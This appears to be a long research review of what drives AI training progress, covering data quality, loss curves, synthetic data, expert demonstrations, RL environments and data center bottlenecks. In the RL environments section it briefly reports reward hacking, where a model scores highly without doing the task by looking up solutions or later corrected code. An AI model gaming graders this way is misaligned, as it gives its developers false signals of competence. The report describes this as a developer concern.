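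The largest reductions in compute come from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The same is true of synthetic data written by a stronger model, so some of the apparent progress from better data comes from compute used earlier. Distillation also helps followers more than leaders, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate.

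Ho isn't convinced that better data explains the whole gap. Some of the studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Ho's second explanation is that a few inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so growth in compute looks like better methods. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. In the year before the review, models improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by inventions that help only at scale.

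Part of the dispute is whether progress that other factors don't explain can be credited to data. Showing that architectures changed little is not enough, because the unexplained remainder also includes any errors in the calculation. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, probably because OpenAI and xAI had different methods and data to begin with. Treating that difference as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers were equally good at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

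Ho and colleagues tried to split the remainder statistically between learning more per token and using parameters better. Most of it seemed to come from learning more per token, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

Small training experiments support both of Ho's explanations. In the one by Patel and Han, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain, but attributing the rest of a million-fold gain to data is a guess.

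### Whether a shortage of text stopped pretraining

In late 2024, news outlets announced that scaling was dead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies were reportedly getting too little return from larger pretraining runs. The disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. A shortage of new text was one obvious possible explanation.

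OpenAI's loss record, which Pachocki published in November 2026, allows a partial check. It shows how well each of 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. GPT-4's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the later model.

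The improvement was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference among the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Gains resumed with GPT-5.3 and have been large since. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record and placed the break in February 2026, with the second line about seven times as steep as the first. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

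Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one, so the timing depends heavily on whether the new pace lasts.

The ratio of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. The first line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.08 over three and a half years. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was that large. OpenAI's loss fell quickly until early 2023, barely changed for almost three years and then fell quickly again.

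A LessWrong user, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that this pattern reflects OpenAI catching up, and that the underlying pace of progress need not have changed. OpenAI had tried for two years to scale up pretraining and failed. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had much more computing capacity than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, which fits within the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. The user doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

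The overall numbers are compatible with catching up. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026. That is about twice the slope of METR's first line but a quarter of the slope of the second.

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published on December 4, supports the same reading. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic had less catching up to do. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

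If catching up fully explains OpenAI's progress, that progress should slow once the company has used its stored-up research and spare capacity. Progress had not slowed by November, when OpenAI already had an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then contains slightly more code and is harder to predict, so a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of that size would hide some of the progress made in the flat years. It would not affect comparisons among later models that share a tokenizer.

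The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Critics also object that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code would overstate their improvement. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a third mixture, and the trend was similar on all three. This answers the objection for open models, but not necessarily for OpenAI's.

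Even with these doubts, it seems unlikely that a shortage of text stopped pretraining. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, when training sets were larger than ever and less unused text remained. Anthropic kept improving during OpenAI's flat years, although both companies could draw on the same public web. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI could still lower its loss by training a larger model, but the model was not useful enough. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

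A shortage of good text may still have slowed pretraining. Nobody outside the companies knows how far the loss would have fallen with twice as much.

### Compute, data and methods in a single curve

The published curves plot loss against time, so they combine the effects of compute, data and methods, which usually all change from one model to the next. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate the effect of compute from the other two.

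Loss alone cannot show whether an improvement came from more compute, a better training method or better data. Under the scaling law with the 2024 constants, giving the earlier example model ten times the compute, and using it to make both the model and the training set about 3.2 times larger, lowers the loss by 0.053. A training method ten times as efficient would lower it by the same amount without extra chips, and so could a better selection of text. Only the first approach would require new data centers, but developers would report the same loss for all three.

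A company could separate these causes by repeating Patel and Han's experiment at full size, but it would be expensive. The smallest version would train each of two recipes on each of two data sets, which takes four runs. At 10^26 FLOP each, the four runs would occupy 100,000 chips for almost four months. The old data set, at 9 billion tokens, would also be far too small for a run of that size. At the frontier, companies cannot test the quality and amount of text separately as they can in a small model. A cheaper step would be for companies to publish the compute and number of tokens behind each point on their curves.

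Loss also leaves out RL tasks, which are training data too. Better RL tasks could make a developer's models much more capable without changing the published curve.

Loss can apparently also improve faster without a matching speedup in test scores. Two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change in trend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason before settling on a result. If so, progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss stays flat, and slower progress in it could hide a gain from pretraining. As long as the indexes show no change in trend, it is too early to say that faster pretraining has sped up AI progress as a whole.

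### What drove progress and what limits it

Better data drove much of the progress since 2019, but another input, such as computing, could still be the binding constraint today. The share of past gains shows which input improved most, and an input may improve a great deal because it was poor to start with and easy to fix. Collections like OpenWebText, for example, left most of the web unused.

Better data also does not make a missing chip matter any less. Forecasters often multiply the compute a developer uses by its gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. If better data makes training 12 times as efficient, each chip does the work of 12 earlier ones, and each chip a company fails to get would have done the same. A company that loses a tenth of its chips therefore loses a tenth of its effective compute, however large the gain from data.

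At the rate Patel and Han measured, better data would make up for that loss in about three months. But the company would have had those improvements anyway, and with all its chips it would be further ahead. Better data offsets a compute shortage only if the shortage leads developers to find improvements they would otherwise have missed or postponed.

Data would limit progress more than compute if data selection stopped yielding gains while compute kept growing. Patel and Han say this could happen because developers can improve a fixed collection only so far and the web is not growing fast enough to replace it. If synthetic data also proved a poor substitute, the main driver of pretraining progress would stall. They say they have no particular reason to expect this, and the 2026 losses show no sign of it.

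Automation could also sustain the gains from better data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who has pointed out that many past data improvements were of a kind that AI systems could find by trial and error, training a model on each candidate data set and keeping the best data set. But each trial is a training run, so this method also takes compute. A company short of chips would have to run fewer or smaller trials, and a data set that works for a small model may not work for a large one.

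In the review for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that developers might make very rapid progress just by building better RL environments, with little growth in training compute, but does not know how far this could go. The more progress developers can make this way, the less a delayed data center would hold back the next frontier model.

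## Making and buying new training data

Developers who want more training data than the public web offers can have a model write it, buy it from experts, or build tasks that a program can grade. Model-written text already makes up a large part of some training sets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model whose training collection held 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them written by other models.

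### Rewriting web pages

Most synthetic text for pretraining begins with a human-written document. A developer selects a page and gives it to a model, called the generator, with an instruction such as to turn the page into questions and answers. The developer may score the results and drop the poor ones before mixing the rest with ordinary web text.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many versions of this procedure. For each version they trained a new model of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained only on DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection, averaged 13.8 out of 100. Rewriting pages as math problems raised the average to 15.3, and rewriting them as tables, lists of common questions or tutorials gave averages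 between 14.3 and 14.8. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.1, so new wording alone did not help.

Using a bigger model to generate the training data rarely helped. A model with 27 billion parameters produced slightly worse data than one with a billion. Variety seemed to matter more than following instructions. In a sample of math problems, only 68% of those from SmolLM2, a small model, came with a complete solution, compared with 100% of those from Qwen 3. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Qwen 3 had opened 7,619 of 10,000 problems in the same way.

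Rewriting can also make text that filters reject useful for training. In one test, training on web pages with the lowest scores for educational value gave an average of 8.8, compared with 11.8 for the highest-scoring pages. A mixture of the best pages and rewritten versions of the worst gave 13.0. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens assumes that most of the web is not worth training on. Rewriting could therefore enlarge the stock considerably if this result holds for models much larger than the one tested.

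Models trained on the rewritten text did worse on everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, a model trained partly on tables scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for one trained on DCLM. But the table format added 18.7 points on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Leaving the original pages out of the training data lowered the average score for the tutorial format from 14.3 to 12.3. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the overall gain may come from training text that resembles the tests.

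Earlier research found that models trained repeatedly on only their own output get steadily worse, an effect called model collapse. Hugging Face, the company where most of the team works, points out that developers avoid this by keeping human text in the mixture. It cites a study of over 1,000 models in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text sped up pretraining five to ten times, with no sign of collapse. DatologyAI, which made the synthetic text for Trinity Large, reports that its own method gives a speedup of up to 7.7 times over open web data. But a developer cannot keep multiplying these gains by rewriting the same page, because each new version contains only information from the page and from the generator's own training.

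### The compute needed for a trillion tokens

If the generator and the new model are the same size, generating a trillion tokens takes a third as much compute as training on them, because each token takes two operations per active parameter to generate and six to train on. Developers can use a much smaller generator, and the experiments above suggest that they usually should.

The operation count understates the chip time needed to generate text, so measured times are a useful check. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An older project, REWIRE, used a model with 70 billion parameters and needed about 352,000 chip-hours to generate 400 billion tokens. The table scales both to a trillion tokens. For training, it assumes a chip sustains 400 trillion operations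 a second.

| Job, for 1 trillion tokens | Compute | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generate with 1.7 billion parameters | 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 30,000 |
| Generate with 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 880,000 |
| Train a model with 13 billion active parameters, such as Trinity Large | 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 54,000 |
| Train a model with 500 billion active parameters | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,100,000 |

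Writing the tokens with the small generator takes 4% as many operations as training Trinity Large on them, but 56% as many chip-hours. The generator writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory, whereas in training it processes many tokens at once. The generator also has to read the source page, which the operation count leaves out.

The small generator would add only about 1.5% to the chip-hours needed to train the 500-billion-parameter model, while the large generator would add 42%. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, generating FinePhrase cost only about $44,000.

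*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the same tendency in complete training runs. Making the synthetic text took 27% of the total computing for a model of 400 million parameters and 19% for one of 1.1 billion, because the generator stayed the same size. For the larger model, the whole procedure still took 2.6 times as much computing as repeating the original text. Its advantage is that fresh versions of the text keep helping after repetition stops doing so, which happens soon.

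A shortage of human writing therefore becomes partly a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer with too few chips would have to cut some of this work, and might have less data as well as a smaller training run. But a company can generate text in scattered data centers, just as it can serve users from them.

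### Buying demonstrations from experts

Some skills hardly appear on the web. Many finished financial spreadsheets are public, for example, but few documents show an analyst building one step by step. Developers pay experts to do such tasks and record their steps, then train a model to imitate them. Experts also grade the model's answers and write the grading criteria.

Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer to do this work, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose AI models, and about two thirds went to the contractors, according to a financial document described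 in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). In November, investors valued the company at $20 billion.

Even that much money buys very little text compared with what pretraining uses. If Mercor's contractors had earned $120 an hour and typed 40 words a minute the whole time, six months of their pay would have bought about 10 billion tokens, roughly the size of OpenWebText, the 2019 collection. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 3,000 times as much. Expert data is worth buying only where it teaches a model something that cheaper text does not.

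Training a model to imitate experts works best when an expert can do the job easily but a program cannot reliably grade the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, explain that imitation needs only one good example of a task, while reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reliable way to tell the good ones from the bad. Developers behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

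The main difficulty is quality control. One researcher asked how a developer can be sure that contractors aren't using a language model. The founder of an RL environment company said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Relying on outside suppliers also has risks. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

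### Building tasks that a program can mark

An RL environment lets the model produce its own examples. It consists of a setting where the model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, plus tasks and a grader. One task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference solution. In programming, the setting can be a project with a known bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model fixed it. Developers can also save successful attempts and use them as demonstrations for another model.

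A task is useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If they all get the same score, the training program has nothing to compare. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts give it a 73% chance of at least one success. At a 0.1% success rate, that chance falls to 6%, and the model would need about 1,300 attempts to reach 73%. More compute therefore makes harder tasks usable as sources of training data, and each rare success is a worked example that no human had to write. This doesn't work for tasks the model cannot do at all.

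Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. At these prices, compute makes up 55% to 92% of the cost of buying a task and training on it, excluding the cost of the environment.

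Total spending is much less certain. In September 2025 the press reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would be about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic's research computing in 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected spending by AI developers to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic's spending with these suppliers below $500 million. The estimate excludes environments that Anthropic builds itself, which the $1 billion may include.

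Math and programming came first because programs can easily check the answers. Suppliers now see rapid growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

Training with a bad grader can make a model worse. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution or finding the corrected code in a later version of the project. Interviewees named this as their chief concern, and removing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Some suppliers also sell hastily made copies of websites that are too buggy for a model to learn from. A cheap task of this kind can waste the $2,400 of compute a developer spends on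 it. Even good graders have limits, because tests can show that a program runs but not whether another engineer could maintain it.

Suppliers say their biggest constraint is keeping quality high as they grow. Extra chips help only partly, because people still have to design the tasks and find loopholes in them. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably increased how much models improve per unit of RL compute.

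### Data shortages when AI does AI research

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, examines a scenario in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a nearly fixed stock of chips. It concludes that data shortages would slow this process but would probably not stop it from accelerating.

The analysis separates shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the same kind of data, such as more coding tasks of a familiar difficulty. A developer short of quality has examples of a skill but needs better ones. A developer short of coverage has no examples of a skill, such as operating a particular factory machine.

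Forethought does not expect the quantity of training data to be a serious obstacle as AI progress accelerates. Better software, by definition, achieves the same capability with less compute or less data, and researchers can use the same collection of text in many experiments.

Quality is a bigger concern. Until now, developers have improved data mostly by finding or copying good human work. They filter out bad pages, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI systems are better than the best people, they would have to create better examples from scratch, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer, which takes compute. Forethought expects this to be harder than copying human work but possible, because a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve.

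Today's models learned how to work with the Transformer, the standard design for language models, from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people have written. A technique that an AI system invented last week would have no such body of writing. Current models learn poorly from a few examples, so adding one paper on the technique to the training data would not be enough. AI systems could write thousands of tutorials and sample programs, but that again takes time and compute, a burden Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

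The argument that progress would still accelerate depends on how the slowdown from data problems changes over time. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. To cancel the acceleration, the slowdown factor would have to double with every advance. Forethought sees no reason for it to grow like that and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

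That reasoning is sound if the handicap stays roughly constant, but Forethought offers little evidence that it would. As AI moves further beyond human work, examples could become harder to check as well as harder to produce, which would increase the handicap. A lack of data could also delay the start of the process. Forethought accepts that automating AI research may first require a lot of data on skills that people rarely write down, such as choosing promising experiments.

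Forethought's discussion of computing casts more doubt on the scenario. As Ho pointed out, some improvements in method help more in larger training runs. Forethought thinks a fixed stock of chips could very plausibly prevent the acceleration altogether if it halved the pace of progress in methods. In that case, the supply of new data centers would matter more than the supply of data.

### Learning from fewer examples

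Forethought's most important premise is that AI research will produce methods that learn as much from far less data. These methods would remove the paradigm tax, and AI systems would then need them to learn ordinary jobs quickly.

People show that it is possible to learn from far fewer words. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 290 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the model covers far more subjects than a person does, and because people also learn by seeing and acting. Evolution may also have built useful knowledge into the brain. Still, the comparison suggests that models could learn much more efficiently.

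Measured progress is small next to that gap. Kim and colleagues achieved a 5.17-fold gain in sample efficiency with unlimited compute, and closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven successive gains of that size. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how much more sample-efficient language model training has become, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's sample efficiency.

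Forethought is more hopeful about other methods. A model can already learn from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, and this takes far less data than training. AI systems could also practice on synthetic data derived from a few real examples, or search for an entirely different way to learn. It thinks some combination of these will probably work, but this is a judgment about future research.

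Another argument in the analysis is that a learning method developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program mastered both games with the same method. This is good evidence that learning methods can transfer, but poor evidence for sample efficiency, because AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself. It turned compute into data, which worked because a program can check who won either game automatically and without error.

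If the premise fails, AI systems might still improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where they can generate their own practice problems and check the answers, but they would learn most other work much more slowly.

### Work that is hard to check

Skeptics expect that slower outcome. The objection that Forethought set out to answer is that automating the whole economy would take millions of recorded examples of every job, and that collecting them would take years or decades. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with procedures on which nobody has yet tested AI models. (Mercor sells such tests, so it benefits if the list is long.)

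The total cost of new training tasks depends on how well models generalize from them. At $2,000 a task, 1,000 tasks for each of 800 occupations would cost $1.6 billion, which large developers could afford. A million tasks for each occupation would cost $1.6 trillion. Forethought describes generalization from RL as fairly limited so far, so the lower figure looks optimistic for current methods.

Forethought replies that an AI that learns efficiently would need only as much experience as a person does, and that people could record it quickly. If 1,000 workers in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience for each job. Many employers would refuse, since their know-how keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome this by paying well or by training a separate model for each client. It guesses that AI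 could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the acceleration.

Recordings help with coverage more than with quality. They show what a doctor did but not whether another treatment would have worked better. A second model can grade the decision against written criteria, but experts have to write those criteria, and the model in training may learn to score well instead of helping the patient. For some decisions, the only reliable check is the outcome, which may take months or years to appear. More compute could produce many more proposed treatments in the meantime, but it would not speed up the patients' results.

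## What must be in place before a data center can run

A developer short of training data usually ends up needing more chips and a data center to run them in. The data center requires land, permits, electricity and a lot of money, each with its own waiting time. It opens when the slowest of these is ready, so a delay to any of the others may not change the opening date.

### Land and permits

The developer first buys the land, leases it or signs an agreement that temporarily keeps other buyers out. It then needs zoning and building approval from the local government and, if it plans to burn gas on the site, an air permit from the state. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, warn that getting from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years. They wrote this for SemiAnalysis, which sells construction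 forecasts to investors and technology companies. The largest AI sites seem to move faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes them as going from empty land to operation in under two years, though land can stand empty for a long time after a developer buys it.

Permitting is the hardest stage to time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a comparison of ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, leaves out early permitting, when residents and local officials can most easily stop a project, because developers rarely publish how long it takes. Once a project has its major permits and has settled how it will get power, the first chips are running after about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The American figure assumes a state that welcomes such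 projects, such as Texas. A 100-megawatt site takes roughly another year to reach full capacity.

An air permit alone can take most of a year. The application for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI's Stargate program, was filed in November 2025. The state aimed to decide by April 2026, then moved the target date to July.

### Electricity

A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a nuclear power plant, and the largest planned AI sites will draw several gigawatts. Before a utility connects a site like this, it checks whether its power plants and lines can meet the extra demand at the busiest times of the year. If they can't, somebody has to add a substation, a line or a power plant. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) covers this problem. A data center takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage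 line or new substation takes about twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). In several major markets, the announced data centers would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

Spare generating capacity is running out too. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) estimates it for each regional grid as the supply operators can rely on when the system is under strain, minus peak demand and a required reserve. A solar farm counts for much less than its full output because it produces nothing after sunset, when some grids now come closest to running short. Measured this way, the United States adds only about 15 GW of dependable supply a year, and factories and homes need some of it. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new data center capacity in 2026 and expects spare supply to fall below zero in 2027. PJM, which runs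 the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, already fell about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target in its auction for 2027–28.

| What the site needs | Reported wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, United States overall | 1–3 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Grid connection, Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Grid connection, most crowded metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
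| Large transformer | over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Gas turbine for a power plant | 3–4 years, against about 18 months in the past | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New gas power plant | at least 4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Generating equipment for the data center's own site | 1–2 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

A single part can delay an entire data center. Manufacturers quote three to five years for one type of bushing, and a large transformer can't ship without it. Utilities also postpone power they have promised, often without paying a penalty. For example, a utility may promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later say it can't deliver them until 2029.

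The shortage of grid power is mostly a shortage at peak hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could take on about 110 GW of new data centers if the centers cut their grid use 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Batteries could cover some of those hours, and owners could move some computing to other times or places. Connection rules also affect the wait. Texas lets new power plants connect before it has finished upgrading the lines, and it takes two to three years to connect them, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Flexible power use and faster connection rules could therefore shorten the wait without any new transformers.

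Many developers now generate power on site, usually from gas, instead of waiting for the grid. This can let a data center open a year or more sooner. The wait for turbines is long, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028, but smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells are easier to get. SpaceX, which runs the data centers built for xAI, expanded its gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July 2026, raising its capacity from about 495 megawatts to more than 1,200.

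On-site power costs more than grid power, pollutes the air and becomes harder to manage at several gigawatts. AI companies have made it cheaper by accepting less reliable power. The traditional standard for data centers, 99.999% uptime, allows about five minutes of outage a year. Many of Meta's AI sites aim for 99%, which allows about three and a half days, and have no backup generators.

### The building, the chips and the money

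The shell of a data center goes up quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment takes longer. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a site in New Jersey in four months, using prefabricated parts, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling took longer than expected. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who followed the work on satellite images, estimate that it took ten or eleven months, which they still consider very fast. xAI set the record in Memphis, where it converted an existing building and had 300 megawatts running after 122 days. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) expected a later site to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after its walls started going up.

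Skilled labor is scarce. Companies building in Abilene, Texas, pay inflated wages and house workers on site, and some now order prefabricated sections so that they need fewer electricians there.

Chips typically arrive last. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computer equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost, so an owner has a strong reason not to pay for them before the building is ready. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, the first Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025, and an estimated 100,000 were running by December.

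AI chips have no public queue like the one for grid connections, so the wait for them is hard to state in months. Several steps in making them are short of capacity. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA lists memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, as bottlenecks alongside power equipment and grid delays. The machines that print the finest circuits are less of a problem. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates that they could in theory produce enough chips by 2031 to fill 780 to 870 GW of data centers, but it forecasts only about 370 GW of AI computing by then and lists high-bandwidth memory among the other bottlenecks.

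A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion, including chips. Developers have to commit much of the money early. Makers of on-site generators commonly ask for 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. Utilities want deposits, letters of credit or a promise to pay for power whether or not the site uses it. A company with little capital therefore waits longer for the same equipment. If it has borrowed, a delay also adds interest and can force it to renegotiate the loan.

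### The critical path

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Suppose the permit takes 10 months, chips 18 and power 30, and the developer starts on all three at once. The site opens in month 30. If the permit comes six months late, the site still opens in month 30, because the permit had 20 months to spare. But if the utility won't begin work without the permit, the power arrives in month 40, and a six-month permit delay moves the opening to month 46.

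Many projects probably fall in between. A utility might study the connection and order a transformer before the permit arrives, but build the substation only afterwards. The middle row of this table shows the case where the last 12 months of power work can't start until the permit arrives.

| How power work depends on the permit | Opening if the permit takes 10 months | 16 months | 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
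| Not at all | month 30 | month 30 | month 30 |
| Last 12 months need the permit | month 30 | month 30 | month 34 |
| All of it waits for the permit | month 40 | month 46 | month 52 |

In the middle case, a six-month delay from a moratorium would not change a project's opening date, but a one-year delay would push it back by four months.

Construction also has to wait for the permit. If the building takes 12 months, it is ready in month 22, and the permit can slip by eight months before it delays the opening. If the developer instead installs its own generators and has power in month 15, the site opens when the building is ready in month 22, and each month of permit delay pushes the opening back by a month. Getting power sooner makes permit delays matter more because the site is no longer waiting for the grid.

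Project Jupiter shows how hard it can be to tell which step is critical. Its developers designed two gas plants to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year each, the threshold for a stricter permit. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. That made the air permit much easier to get but didn't bring the opening any closer, because the fuel cells needed gas from a pipeline that hadn't been built. In March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

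SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029. The original plan was to start operating in late 2026, and in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Even an air permit granted on the first day would have saved no time, because the delay came largely from permissions for the pipeline, not the data center.

### The cost of a year's delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center to see what matters most to its owner. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening three months late reduces that by $178 million, and opening a year late reduces it by $543 million, or about 5.5%. The year's delay costs more than doubling the price of electricity ($441 million) or losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million).

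The loss is smaller than the income the site would have earned in that year. At full capacity, the site brings in nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year, but in the model it runs for twelve years from whenever it opens, so a delay mostly postpones income. The loss is larger if the chips lose their value faster than that or if the owner has already bought them. A frontier developer may also lose more than an ordinary landlord, because it has fewer chips for training and research in the meantime.

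The exact figure depends heavily on the price of computing, which the model assumes is $10 an hour for Nvidia's GB200. Raising revenue by 5% adds about 8.5% to the site's value, more than a year's delay takes away, so an error in forecasting prices could easily matter more than timing. The team cautions that the ranking of costs is more reliable than the amounts. The ranking also explains why developers pay extra for gas turbines. By this model, an owner should be willing to pay double the normal price of electricity to open a year sooner.

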